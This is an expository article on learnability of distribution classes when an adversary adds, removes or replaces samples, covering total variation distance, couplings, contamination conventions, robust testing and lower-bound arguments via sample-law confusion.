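# Learnability under adversarial data manipulation and the role of distances between distributions

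## Learning from samples that someone has altered

In learning under adversarial data manipulation, a subject in statistics and theoretical computer science, a learner tries to infer a probability distribution or labelling function from data points that an adversary has altered. The adversary may add false points, remove true ones or replace some with others, up to a fixed limit. Researchers study when the learner can still get close to the truth, how close, and how much data this takes.

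Online reviews are a familiar example of altered samples. A shop wants to know the spread of opinions among its customers, but rivals post fake reviews and a manufacturer gets the worst ones deleted. The adversary doesn't have to represent a person. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* that nature rarely samples from an exact Gaussian distribution, so a learner who assumes one is already working with data that deviate from the model.

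Researchers in robust statistics were the first to study samples altered by an adversary. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2025) traces such adversaries back to John Tukey's work of 1960 and Peter Huber's of 1964. Leslie Valiant introduced one to learning theory in 1985 with "malicious noise", in which every example has a fixed chance of coming from the adversary instead of the true source.

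### Distribution learning and total variation

Without an adversary, the task is distribution learning, which statisticians also call density estimation. The learner receives m independent draws from an unknown target distribution p and must output a distribution close to p. The learner also knows that p belongs to a class C of distributions, such as all Gaussians in d-dimensional space. It needs some such prior knowledge because a finite sample is compatible with too many distributions.

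"Close" needs a measure, and the usual one is the total variation distance, or TV. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event:

TV(p, q) = max over events A of |p(A) − q(A)|

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. (On infinite domains a supremum takes the place of the maximum.)

In an example from the lecture notes *Coupling* (Oveis Gharan, 2023), the distribution p gives the outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and q gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The event "the outcome is 2" has probability 0.5 under p and 0.4 under q, a gap of 0.1. No event has a larger gap, so TV(p, q) = 0.1.

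The same number comes out of a sum over single outcomes:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)| = ½ (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1

This is half the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences. The sum is halved because it counts each discrepancy twice, once where q has too little probability and once where it has too much.

TV can also be computed using couplings. A coupling of p and q is a random procedure that produces a pair (X, Y) in which X follows p and Y follows q. X and Y may depend on each other in any way, and the aim is to make them agree as often as possible. In this example, the procedure can output (1, 1) with probability 0.2, (2, 2) with probability 0.4, (3, 3) with probability 0.3, and (2, 1) with probability 0.1. Then X equals 2 with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, matching p, and Y equals 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, matching q. X and Y differ with probability 0.1.

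No other coupling makes X and Y agree more often, because they cannot both equal x with probability greater than the smaller of p(x) and q(x), and those minima add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9. Valiant and Wootters (2025), in *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling*, prove that, in general, TV is the smallest probability of disagreement that any coupling achieves.

The form with events describes how well anyone can tell p from q. If a fair coin decides which of the two produces a single draw, the best possible guess is right with probability ½(1 + TV), which is 55 per cent at a distance of 0.1. The form with couplings describes how much of the data someone must change to turn draws from p into draws from q. At the same distance, changing one point in ten on average is enough. The coupling form is why TV suits the study of altered data so well.

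### When a class is learnable

A class C is realizably learnable if there is a learner A and a function m(ε, δ) with the following property. For every target p in C, every error ε and every failure probability δ, if the learner gets a sample S of at least m(ε, δ) independent draws from p, then TV(A(S), p) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest such m is the sample complexity of the class. "Realizable" refers to the assumption that p lies in C. The definition does not limit the learner's running time.

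Coins are the simplest case. The TV distance between two coins is the difference between their probabilities of heads, so Valiant and Wootters' pair, a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 0.6, lies at distance 0.1. The learner estimates the probability of heads by the share of heads it has seen. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the share after m flips differs from the true probability by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). So ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) flips are enough to keep the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05 that is 738 flips, and halving ε multiplies the number by four.

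The definition is demanding because a single sample size m(ε, δ) must work for every target in the class. For example, the class of uniform distributions over finite sets of whole numbers is not learnable. Ben-David and colleagues use a lemma stating that a learner needs at least k draws to estimate, even roughly, a uniform distribution over an unknown subset of the numbers from 1 to 4k. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no finite sample size works for the whole class.

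### What the adversary may do, and when

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) classifies adversaries by the changes they can make and by whether they are adaptive. An additive adversary can only add points, a subtractive adversary can only remove them, and a replacement adversary can exchange points for others. An oblivious adversary alters the distribution before sampling, so the learner still receives independent draws, but from the altered distribution. An adaptive adversary alters the sample itself after sampling.

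In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025), an oblivious adversary fully knows the target distribution and the learner's algorithm. The term is slightly misleading, since the only thing the adversary doesn't know is which samples will be drawn.

A sample of ten points shows the difference. Let the target be the p from above, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and let the ten draws be 2, 3, 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 2. The adversary has a budget of η = 0.1, or one point in ten, and wants the learner to underestimate the probability of outcome 1.

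An adaptive adversary can see that the sample contains only one 1. If it can remove points, it deletes the 1, and the learner gets nine points with no sign that 1 is possible. If it can replace points, it changes the 1 to a 2. If it can only add points, the 1 stays in the sample, and the adversary can at most reduce its share by adding an eleventh point, such as another 2.

An oblivious adversary must choose a rule before seeing the sample and apply it to each point without regard to the others. Suppose the value 1 has probability 0.2. An adversary that replaces points might change each 1 to a 2 with probability one half, which moves 0.1 of the probability from 1 to 2. One that removes points might delete each 1 with probability one half and fill the gaps with fresh draws from the distribution that remains. One that adds points might put a 2 in each position with probability 0.1, regardless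 of the point that would have been there.

| Power | Adaptive: what the learner receives | Oblivious: probabilities of 1, 2, 3 for each point | Chance that the blind rule spares the lone 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add | one 1, seven 2s, three 3s | 0.18, 0.55, 0.27 | 0.9 |
| Remove | six 2s, three 3s | 0.11, 0.56, 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Replace | seven 2s, three 3s | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.5 |

The budgets in the two middle columns limit the two adversaries differently. An adaptive adversary may alter one point in every sample of ten. An oblivious adversary may alter a tenth of the probability, so the number of points it affects varies with the draw. If this sample had contained four 1s, the blind replacement rule would have changed two of them on average. The adaptive adversary can also choose which point to alter after seeing the sample, which gives it an advantage. In ten draws from the untouched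 p, the outcome 1 fails to appear with probability 0.107. The blind replacement rule raises this probability to 0.349. An adaptive adversary that replaces a 1 whenever the sample contains one raises it to 0.376, because it succeeds whenever the clean sample has at most one 1.

An adaptive adversary can also destroy the independence of the draws by choosing which samples to alter. Suppose it alters only samples with exactly one 1. The learner then sometimes receives no 1s and sometimes two or more, but never exactly one, which is impossible for independent draws from one fixed distribution.

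Blanc and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of adversary by the order of quantifiers. A learner withstands oblivious adversaries if, for every permitted change to the distribution, it succeeds on most samples. It withstands adaptive adversaries if, for most samples, it succeeds under every permitted change to the sample. In both cases the learner receives the points in no meaningful order, so it cannot identify an added point by its position.

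Most of these adversaries have several names in the literature. Oblivious addition is called Huber contamination, and security researchers call adaptive addition data poisoning. Adaptive replacement is called "strong contamination" and, in supervised learning, "nasty noise". For oblivious replacement, *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) lists "general, non-adaptive, contamination", "TV-contamination" and "TV-noise". The last two names fit because this adversary may pick any distribution within TV distance η of the target.

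### How authors count the budget

The budget η is the fraction of the data, or of the probability, that the adversary may alter. For removal and replacement there is little room for confusion, because authors take the fraction of the original sample or of the original distribution. (Some models charge by how far a point moves, and not by the number of points.)

The conventions for measuring added points differ. In Huber's model, the learner draws from (1 − η)p + ηr, where the adversary chooses the distribution r, so η is a share of the final mixture. Lechner and colleagues, who study adaptive adversaries, instead define η as the number of added points divided by the size of the clean sample. With 1,000 clean points and η = 0.2, their adversary adds 200 points, a sixth of the 1,200 that the learner sees. Blanc and colleagues also study adaptive adversaries but keep Huber's meaning, so their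 adversary can add nη/(1 − η) points to n clean ones. In the same example, that is 250 points, a fifth of the 1,250 that the learner sees. Blanc and Valiant also keep Huber's meaning but fix the total sample size, so a sample of 1,000 has 800 clean points and 200 added ones.

If an adversary adds points equal in number to a share s of the clean sample, those points make up a share s/(1 + s) of the final sample. The two shares are nearly equal at s = 0.01. At s = 1, the adversary has doubled the sample, and the final share is one half. For s up to 1, the two shares differ by a factor of at most two, so switching conventions can change the constant in a theorem but cannot make a bounded constant unbounded.

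### Robust learnability

When an adversary can alter the sample, the learner can no longer expect an arbitrarily small error. Suppose the target is a coin with heads probability either 0.5 or 0.7, and an oblivious replacement adversary has a budget of 0.1. The adversary can turn a fifth of the first coin's tails into heads, or a seventh of the second coin's heads into tails. In both cases the learner sees flips with heads probability 0.6. More flips let the learner estimate the 0.6 more precisely, but they give no information about which coin the adversary started from. Any answer is therefore off by at least 0.1, the adversary's budget, for one of the two coins.

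So the definition has to let the error grow with η. A class C is α-robustly learnable against an adversary V with budget η if some learner A achieves, for every target p in C, every ε and δ, and all sample sizes above some finite m(ε, δ),

TV(A(V(S)), p) ≤ αη + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here S is the clean sample and V(S) is what the adversary makes of it. (An oblivious adversary changes p before the draw, and the bound on the error keeps the same form.) More data shrink ε and leave αη as it is. With α = 2 and a budget of 0.05, the learner can get its error as near to 0.1 as it likes and has no guarantee of anything better. Once αη reaches 1 the guarantee is empty, because no TV distance exceeds 1. Lechner and colleagues take α to be at least 1, in line with the coins.

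Authors vary the definition in ways that change its constants. Ben-David and colleagues mostly ask the learner to approximate the contaminated mixture it draws from, (1 − η)p + ηr, rather than the clean p. The mixture lies within η of p, so by the triangle inequality a learner with constant α for one goal has a constant of at most α + 1 for the other. Ben-David and colleagues also assume that the learner does not know η, and cite a general method for converting a learner that needs to know η into one that does not.

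### Who commits first

The adversary's strategy is rarely known in advance, so a learner should work against a whole set of adversaries, such as all adaptive additive ones. The definition for this case requires a single learner, with a single sample complexity, to work for every target and every adversary in the set. Because the learner is fixed first, the adversary can use knowledge of its procedure to choose the most harmful manipulation.

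When a class fails this test, the failure may still be fairly mild. Every learner loses to some adversary, but different learners may lose to different ones, just as each move in rock-paper-scissors loses to a different move. A learner designed for an adversary known in advance might therefore do well.

In a harsher situation, a single fixed adversary defeats every learner. Lechner and colleagues call an adversary V a universal α-adversary if C is not α-robustly learnable against V. Even if a learner is tailored to V, it fails to meet the bound αη + ε on some target in C. They define an adaptive adversary as a function, possibly random, from samples to samples, so a universal adversary of this kind would defeat all learners without knowing which learner it faces or which target produced the data.

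## Which pairs of targets can be made identical

Suppose the learner has unlimited data and the adversary is oblivious. The adversary turns the target p into some other distribution g, and the learner gets to know g exactly, so there is no sampling error. The only remaining difficulty is that, as with the two coins, an adversary may be able to make different targets identical. If it can turn both p and q into the same g, the learner has to give the same answer for both, and the error for p or for q is at least half the distance between them.

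Whether the adversary can make p and q identical depends only on TV(p, q), its budget, and whether it removes, adds or replaces data.

### The overlap of two densities

The densities of p and q can be drawn as two curves on the same axes, each with an area of 1 beneath it, or as two bar charts if there are finitely many outcomes. The area under both curves is the area under min(p, q), which is 1 − TV(p, q). The area under at least one curve is the area under max(p, q), which is 1 + TV(p, q). In the earlier example, p gives the outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and q gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The TV distance is 0.1, so the minima add up to 0.9 and the maxima to 1.1.

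An adversary that removes a fraction η of p keeps a piece of area 1 − η under the curve of p and rescales it to area 1. To reach the same g from q, it needs a piece that also lies under the curve of q, so the piece has to fit under the lower outline. It fits exactly when 1 − TV(p, q) ≥ 1 − η, which means

TV(p, q) ≤ η (removal)

In the example, a budget of 0.1 is just enough to make p and q identical. The adversary deletes probability 0.1 from outcome 2 if the target is p, and from outcome 1 if the target is q. Either way, the remaining probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, which rescale to 0.222, 0.444 and 0.333.

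An adversary that adds points shrinks p to area 1 − η and stacks the new points on top, so g must lie on or above (1 − η)p everywhere. If g also has to come from q, it must lie on or above the whole upper outline, shrunk by the same factor. Since g has area 1, there is room for this exactly when (1 − η)(1 + TV(p, q)) ≤ 1, which means

TV(p, q) ≤ η/(1 − η) (addition)

Here a budget of 1/11, about 0.091, is enough to make the example pair identical. The adversary adds only 1s if the target is p and only 2s if it is q. In either case, the learner sees probabilities of 0.273, 0.455 and 0.273.

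An adversary that replaces points can reach any g within η of the target. If g is within η of both p and q, the triangle inequality puts p and q at most 2η apart. Conversely, the average of p and q runs midway between the two outlines and lies at distance TV(p, q)/2 from each target, so the adversary can use it whenever

TV(p, q) ≤ 2η (replacement)

For the example pair, that takes a budget of only 0.05.

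Addition appears able to make slightly more pairs identical than removal only because of how η is defined. The limit above uses Huber's convention. If η is instead the number of added points as a fraction of the clean data, the condition for addition becomes TV(p, q) ≤ η, the same as for removal. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses a third convention, which amounts to measuring the removed points as a fraction of those that remain, and the condition for removal becomes TV(p, q) ≤ η/(1 + η). Under any convention, the two operations are mirror images, and Blanc and colleagues define the amount of removal needed to get from p to g as the amount of addition needed to get from g to p.

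With Huber's convention, the gap becomes large for large budgets. At η = ½, an adversary that adds or replaces points can make any two distributions look identical by showing the learner an even mixture of both. An adversary that removes points can never do this to two distributions with no outcome in common, because they share no probability mass that it could keep.

### How large a shift can hide in a Gaussian

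Let p be the standard Gaussian N(0, 1) and q the same bell curve moved to the right by μ. The curves cross halfway, at μ/2, so the event that best tells them apart is "the point lies below μ/2". Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x. The event then has probability Φ(μ/2) under p and 1 − Φ(μ/2) under q, and therefore

TV(N(0, 1), N(μ, 1)) = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1

Setting this equal to each of the three limits and solving for μ gives the largest shift that the adversary can hide.

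| Adversary | Largest TV it can hide | The same at η = 0.05 | Largest hidden shift μ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removes | η | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| Adds | η/(1 − η) | 0.053 | 0.132 |
| Replaces | 2η | 0.100 | 0.251 |

The removing adversary thins out one side of the target here rather than cutting off a tail. If the target is N(0, 1), it deletes a point at x below the crossing with probability 1 − q(x)/p(x), which is about 12 per cent at x = −1 and 23 per cent at x = −2. It keeps every point above the crossing. If the target is N(μ, 1), it does the same in mirror image. Both procedures leave the same bell curve with a slight kink at μ/2, so a learner cannot tell which side the adversary thinned out.

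Any learner's worst-case error in the mean is at least half the hidden shift, or 0.063 for removal, 0.066 for adding and 0.126 for replacement. In this class, a learner can achieve exactly this error by reporting the median of g. If an adding adversary puts its 5 per cent far out to the right, the median moves from 0 to the point m where 0.95 × Φ(m) = 0.5, which is m = 0.066. The same calculation for removal and replacement gives the other two values. So for Gaussians with known variance and unlimited data, all of the unavoidable error comes from pairs of targets that can be made identical. The average does far worse, since an adversary that moves 5 per cent of the points to 1,000,000 moves it by about 50,000.

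### Just past the limit

*A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) studies the Scheffé test, a simple test for two targets p and q that are too far apart to be made identical. Let A be the event on which p has a higher density than q. The learner picks whichever of p and q gives A a probability closer to the share of the sample that falls in A.

The probabilities p(A) and q(A) differ by exactly TV(p, q), and an adversary with budget η can move the probability of A by at most η. If TV(p, q) exceeds 2η, the altered probability therefore stays on the correct side of the halfway point, and enough draws will show which side that is. Chen and colleagues prove that the two error probabilities (choosing q when the target is p, and the reverse) add up to at most

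4 exp(−½ n (TV(p, q) − 2η)²)

after n draws. Take N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 1), which are 0.197 apart. With a budget of 0.05, 924 draws bring the bound down to 0.05, whereas 225 would do without an adversary. They state the theorem for Huber's model, but their proof works for every g within η of the target, and so for removal and replacement as well.

The classical likelihood ratio test fails here because it multiplies the ratio of the two densities over all points, so a single outlier can dominate the product. In the same Gaussian example, one false point at x = 1,000 favours q as strongly as about 4,000 typical draws from N(0, 1) favour p. Huber clipped the ratio from above and below to fix this. His test is exactly optimal against addition, but the learner has to know η to set the clipping levels, and no one can estimate η from the data when the added points may be anything. The Scheffé test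 counts each point once, as inside or outside A, and doesn't require the learner to know η.

The proof of this optimality relies on a least favourable pair, meaning one altered version of p and one of q that are harder to tell apart than any other two. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* proves that such pairs also exist for removal and gives exact expressions for them, which its authors call surprising. For a single pair of targets, then, removal is about as tractable as addition.

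### The modulus of continuity

So far the error has been either TV or the distance between two means. A statistician may care about something else, such as the height of the density at one point. Let L(p, q) be the loss from answering q when the target is p. The modulus of continuity of a class C is the largest loss between two members that lie within a given TV distance t:

ω(t) = sup of L(p, q) over all p, q in C with TV(p, q) ≤ t

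Given the limits above, the largest loss between two targets that the adversary can make identical is ω(η) for removal, ω(η/(1 − η)) for addition and ω(2η) for replacement. The last column of the table gives these values for Gaussians, with the difference in means as the loss.

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, turn this into a general lower bound. If every learner has, for some target, an error of at least M(0) on clean data with some constant probability, then against an adding adversary every learner has an error of at least the larger of M(0) and ω(η/(1 − η)), up to constant factors. The proof takes the pair of targets that attains the modulus. For each target, the adversary adds points where the other target's density is higher, in proportion to the difference, which makes the two mixtures identical, as in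 the upper-outline picture. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) applies the same technique to adversaries limited by how far they move the points.

The bound also shows when contamination starts to matter. For a Gaussian in d dimensions with known covariance, the squared error in the mean is of order d/n on clean data, and contamination contributes a term of order η². Chen and colleagues show that Tukey's median, a version of the median for several dimensions, achieves the larger of the two, for η below 1/5. With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, it can therefore absorb on the order of 1,000 outliers before the error grows faster than a constant factor. Taking the ordinary median of each coordinate separately tolerates only about 100. (Tukey's median is hard to compute in high dimensions.)

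The minimum distance rule, an old and very general learner, comes close to this limit. It picks the member of C nearest to g. The target is within η of g, so the chosen member is too, and the two are within 2η of each other. The rule's loss is therefore at most ω(2η), a bound that Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, credit to David Donoho and Richard Liu. If the loss obeys the triangle inequality, no learner can guarantee a loss below half of ω(2η) against replacement, so the rule is within a factor of two of the best possible. Donoho and Liu (1988), in *The "Automatic" Robustness of Minimum Distance Functionals*, compare it with all rules that give the right answer on uncontaminated distributions. The minimum distance rule's sensitivity to contamination is at most twice the smallest that any of them achieves, and the budget at which it breaks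 down completely is at least half the best possible.

The size of ω depends on the class. For the mean over all distributions, ω is infinite, as the example of the faraway points shows. Zhu and colleagues use the removal condition to find classes where it is finite. They call a distribution resilient if deleting any fraction η of it moves its mean by at most ρ. If two resilient distributions are within η of each other, the lower-outline picture shows that deleting a fraction η from either one can produce the same distribution. The mean of this shared distribution is within ρ of both original means, so those are at most 2ρ apart. The overlap that helps an adversary hide the target therefore also limits the error the adversary can cause. Deleting the top tenth of a standard Gaussian lowers its mean by 0.195, so two distributions that are this resilient and 0.1 apart have means that differ by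 at most 0.39, whatever their shapes. For two Gaussians, the actual difference is 0.251.

The modulus also depends on the loss, and it can shrink much more slowly than the budget. *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (2017) studies how to estimate a density at a single point. If the density has smoothness β, the modulus for the squared error is of order η^(2β/(β+1)), so for β = 1 the error is of order √η. This happens because a narrow bump can be high yet contain very little probability. When the slope is bounded, a bump of height h needs a width of order h, so its area is of order h², and an adversary with a budget of 0.01 can hide a bump of height about 0.1. At a budget of 0.0001 the height is about 0.01, a hundred times the budget. This ratio keeps growing as the budget shrinks, so no constant α can bound the error by αη, even with unlimited data.

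Chen and colleagues find a similar effect when a curve is observed under random noise and the loss is the largest error anywhere on the curve. For β = 1, that error is of order η^(2/3).

### When the loss is TV itself

Distribution learning measures error in TV, so ω(t) ≤ t by definition. An oblivious adversary can make two targets identical only if they are at most min(2η, 1) apart. The minimum distance rule has an error of at most 2η for any class, so with unlimited data every class is robustly learnable with α = 2, whether the adversary removes, adds or replaces data.

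The obstacle therefore explains why the error can't fall below a constant times the budget, as with the two coins, but it can't explain why a class would fail to be α-robustly learnable for any α. Assuming unlimited data hides that kind of failure. For example, the class of uniform distributions over finite sets of whole numbers isn't learnable even with a budget of zero, although someone who knew g exactly could read off the answer.

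Serious failures have to come from finite samples, where the plain minimum distance rule stops working. The empirical distribution of n draws from a Gaussian gives each drawn point probability 1/n. The set of drawn points has probability 1 under this distribution and 0 under the Gaussian, so the TV distance between the two is 1, however large n is. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing probabilities only on a restricted collection of events. If the events are half-spaces in d dimensions, for example, the largest difference between a half-space's probability under the sample and under the source shrinks like √(d/n).

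When there are only two targets, having a finite sample is not enough to make learning fail. The bound for the Scheffé test depends on p and q only through their distance, so one sample size works for every pair in a class that is, say, 3η apart. Chen and colleagues build a learner from these tests. It takes a finite list of candidates, chosen so that every target is within a small distance ζ of at least one of them, runs the test on every pair of candidates, and outputs the one that wins most often. With enough data, its error is at most about 8η + 9ζ, and the sample size it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

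This argument also uses only that g is within η of the target, so a class that becomes unlearnable under oblivious removal can't have a finite list of this kind for every ζ. A class without such lists can remain learnable. For example, the Gaussians N(μ, 1) with arbitrary μ have none, but the median still works for them.

In the cases Donoho and Liu studied in *Geometrizing Rates of Convergence, II* (1991), the whole estimation problem reduced to pairs because the full testing problem was about as difficult as its hardest two-point subproblem. Robust learnability of whole classes doesn't always reduce to pairs. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every learnable class remains learnable when an adversary adds points, but that some do not when it removes them. The limits for pairs don't reflect this difference. In Huber's convention, removal can make slightly fewer pairs identical than addition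 can, and when both budgets count against the clean data, the two adversaries can make exactly the same pairs identical. The extra harm from removal must therefore arise with finite samples from many possible targets at once, where the learner has to distinguish the distributions of whole samples without seeing g.

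## When manipulated samples cannot be told apart

A learner with finite data never sees the altered distribution g itself. It sees m points, and it fails if targets that are far apart produce much the same points. To make this exact, one has to compare sample laws, that is, the probability distributions of all m points together. There are then three distances to keep apart:

- TV(p, q), the distance between the targets, is the error from answering q when the target is p.
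- TV(g_p, g_q), the distance between what an oblivious adversary makes of p and what it makes of q, measures how well anyone can tell the two apart from a single draw.
- TV(V(p^m), V(q^m)), the distance between the manipulated sample laws, measures how well anyone can tell them apart from everything the learner receives. Here p^m is the law of m independent draws from p, and V(p^m) is the law of what the adversary V makes of those draws.

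If an adaptive adversary makes the draws dependent, no single altered distribution describes its samples, so any comparison must be between the joint distributions of whole samples.

Two distributions can be far apart even when their manipulated versions are nearly identical. Suppose the points lie on a circle, p is uniform, and q has a density with n ripples, (1 + cos nx)/2π. The total variation (TV) distance between p and q is 1/π, about 0.318, for every n. An adversary that can move any number of points, but has a limited budget for how far they move, shifts every point by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. The noise leaves p unchanged and smooths out the ripples of q. For n = 50, the altered distributions are only 0.0000012 apart, and the joint distributions of 1,000 noisy draws are at most 0.0012 apart. *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under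 Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) also gives a sequence of densities that does not converge in TV, although the noisy versions do.

### A known target and a random one

For two fixed distributions at distance t > 0, more data always helps. The distance between their sample laws obeys

1 − 2 exp(−mt²/2) ≤ TV(p^m, q^m) ≤ 1 − (1 − t)^m

Coupling the draws one by one gives the upper bound. Each pair of draws agrees with probability 1 − t, so all m pairs agree with probability (1 − t)^m. For the lower bound, we count the draws that fall in the event on which p and q differ most, as in the Scheffé test. Both bounds tend to 1 as m grows. For a fair coin and one with heads probability 0.6, the distance is 0.1 after one flip, 0.26 after 10, 0.69 after 100 and 0.999 after 1,000.

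If two targets are the only candidates, an adversary that can't make them identical will therefore lose to a learner with enough data. In a large class, the adversary can also use a meta-distribution Q, which is a probability distribution over members of the class. We write |Q|^m for the distribution of a sample produced by drawing one target q from Q and then drawing m points from q. The learner has to recognise that its data came from some target drawn from Q without knowing which one.

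Lechner and colleagues illustrate their method with the birthday problem, which shows how hard it can be to tell samples apart. Let p be uniform on 1,000,000 points and each q uniform on a random half of them. Every q is at distance ½ from p, because the half that q leaves out has probability ½ under p and 0 under q.

| Draws | Distance between sample laws, half known | Distance between sample laws, half random |
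| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | above 0.99 |

Someone who knows the half can tell that the draws come from p as soon as a point falls outside it. Ten draws from p all fall inside the half with probability 1/1,024. If the half is random and unknown, a single draw doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because every point is equally likely when averaged over all halves, exactly as under p.

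With 100 draws, only a repeated point helps to tell p from q. If no point repeats, a sample from p and a sample from a random half are both uniformly random choices of 100 different points. There are 4,950 pairs of draws, and each pair coincides with probability 1 in 1,000,000 under p and 1 in 500,000 under q, so a repeat occurs with probability about 0.005 under p and 0.01 under q. The two sample distributions are otherwise alike, so they differ by at most about 0.01.

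The 0.005 in the table is the exact distance rounded to one significant digit. It follows from a lemma in *Product testing with single-copy measurements* (2025), a quantum information paper: if every outcome is at least 1 − δ times as likely under one distribution as under another, their TV distance is at most δ. Every sequence of 100 points is at least 0.995 times as likely under the random half as under p, and sequences with a repeated point are more likely under the random half than under p.

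By 10,000 draws, the random half can be told from the full set by its number of repeats, about 100 against 50. Making them hard to tell apart again takes more points. With 100m² points in all, the distributions of m draws from each stay within 0.01 of each other, so 10,000 draws require ten billion points. A class that contains the uniform distributions on finite sets of every size therefore has a suitable p and Q for every m. Both must change with m. If they stay fixed, a long enough sample will distinguish any q in Q from p, because the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities.

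Distances larger than ½ can also stay hidden. Suppose p is uniform on 500 million points and each q is uniform on a random 500,000 of them. Then p and q are 0.999 apart, but the distribution of 100 draws from p differs from that of 100 draws from a randomly chosen q by at most about 0.01. In Lechner and colleagues' version, each q keeps only a fraction 2^(−m) of the points, so the distance tends to 1 as m grows.

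There is no adversary in this example, because the class defeats learners without one. When a class is learnable, its samples must contain some clue to the target, and an adversary with a small budget has to hide that clue. (The next section describes a class in which the clue is a single identifying point.)

### Confusion and the error it forces

Lechner and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Two adversaries V₁ and V₂ successfully (γ, ζ)-confuse samples of size m from a class C if there are a target p in C and a meta-distribution Q over C such that

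TV(p, q) > γ for every q in the support of Q, and

TV(V₁(|Q|^m), V₂(p^m)) < ζ

In the birthday example, both adversaries do nothing, γ is any number below ½, and ζ is 0.01. The harmful combination is a large γ with a small ζ.

The paper's lemma states that, under confusion, for every learner there is a target in C and one of the two adversaries for which the learner's error exceeds γ/2 with probability at least (1 − ζ)/2. Its proof is by contradiction, but the same steps also give a direct proof.

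For any learner, let a be the probability that its answer is within γ/2 of p when p is the target and V₂ manipulates the sample. The learner then errs by more than γ/2 with probability 1 − a, so a must be large for this failure to be rare.

Now suppose the data come from Q and V₁ instead. Whether the learner's answer lies within γ/2 of p depends only on the manipulated sample and any randomness in the learner. The probability of any event differs by less than ζ between the two sample laws, so the learner still answers within γ/2 of p with probability above a − ζ. For example, if ζ = 0.01 and a learner answers near p in 90 per cent of cases when the target is p, it also does so in at least 89 per cent of cases when the target is a random q. This is the only step in the proof that uses the closeness of the sample laws.

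The probability a − ζ is an average over the members of Q, so for at least one q the learner's answer is within γ/2 of p at least that often. Since p and q are more than γ apart, any such answer is more than γ/2 from q by the triangle inequality. On this q the learner therefore errs by more than γ/2 with probability above a − ζ.

The two failure probabilities, 1 − a and a − ζ, add up to 1 − ζ. The learner's choice of a determines how this total is split, but the larger probability is always at least (1 − ζ)/2. For 100 draws in the birthday example, every learner errs by at least ¼ on some target with probability about 0.495.

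The lemma somewhat understates the learner's error here. Any fixed answer has, on average, half of its probability outside a random half of the points, and the 100 points the learner has seen barely change this, so its typical error on a random q is close to ½. The triangle inequality gives a bound of only about half that because it allows for an answer halfway between p and q, which the learner could give only if it knew q.

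### From one sample size to all

A failure at m = 100 doesn't rule out success at m = 1,000,000. To show that a class is not α-robustly learnable, Lechner and colleagues require confusion at every sample size. Let V₁ and V₂ have budgets η₁ and η₂, pick any γ′ > 0, and set

γ = 2α · max(η₁, η₂) + 2γ′

If, for some fixed γ and ζ < 1, the pair (γ, ζ)-confuses samples of every size m, then C is not α-robustly learnable against any set of adversaries that includes both.

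The formula sets γ/2 equal to α · max(η₁, η₂) + γ′, the error an α-robust learner guarantees with ε = γ′. For example, if α = 3, both budgets are 0.05 and γ′ = 0.05, then γ = 0.4. Given enough data, a 3-robust learner would have to keep its error to at most 0.2 with any desired confidence. But at every sample size, the lemma gives a target on which the error exceeds 0.2 with probability at least (1 − ζ)/2.

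Learning can fail even when ζ is large. At ζ = 0.9, the lemma still gives a failure probability of at least 0.05 for every m, so the learner can't satisfy a definition that must hold for every δ. The adversary only has to prevent the sample laws from separating completely.

The size of γ relative to the budget matters much more. No TV distance exceeds 1, so with a budget of 0.05 the theorem can refute only values of α below 10. Refuting every α requires adversaries with smaller and smaller budgets that hide distances many times larger than their budgets. Two fixed targets are not enough, because an oblivious adversary can make them identical only if their distance is at most 2η, which would refute only values of α below 1.

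Lechner and colleagues also prove the theorem with αη replaced by any continuous, increasing function f(η) with f(0) = 0. Only the formula for γ changes, to 2 · max(f(η₁), f(η₂)) + 2γ′. The theorem therefore does not depend on requiring an error proportional to η, which might be too strict because √η is the best possible rate for some losses.

### One adversary on both sides

If V₁ and V₂ are the same adversary V, the theorem gives the stronger conclusion that V is a universal α-adversary, which no learner can withstand.

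The three-outcome example from the previous section shows why two different adversaries may not be enough for this. There, an adversary with a budget of 1/11 makes p and q identical by adding only 1s to p and only 2s to q, so the learner cannot tell them apart. But if the learner knows that it faces the rule that adds 1s, it sees outcome 1 with probability 0.273 if the target is p and 0.364 if it is q, and it can distinguish the two with enough draws. The adversary made them identical by choosing the rule based on the target.

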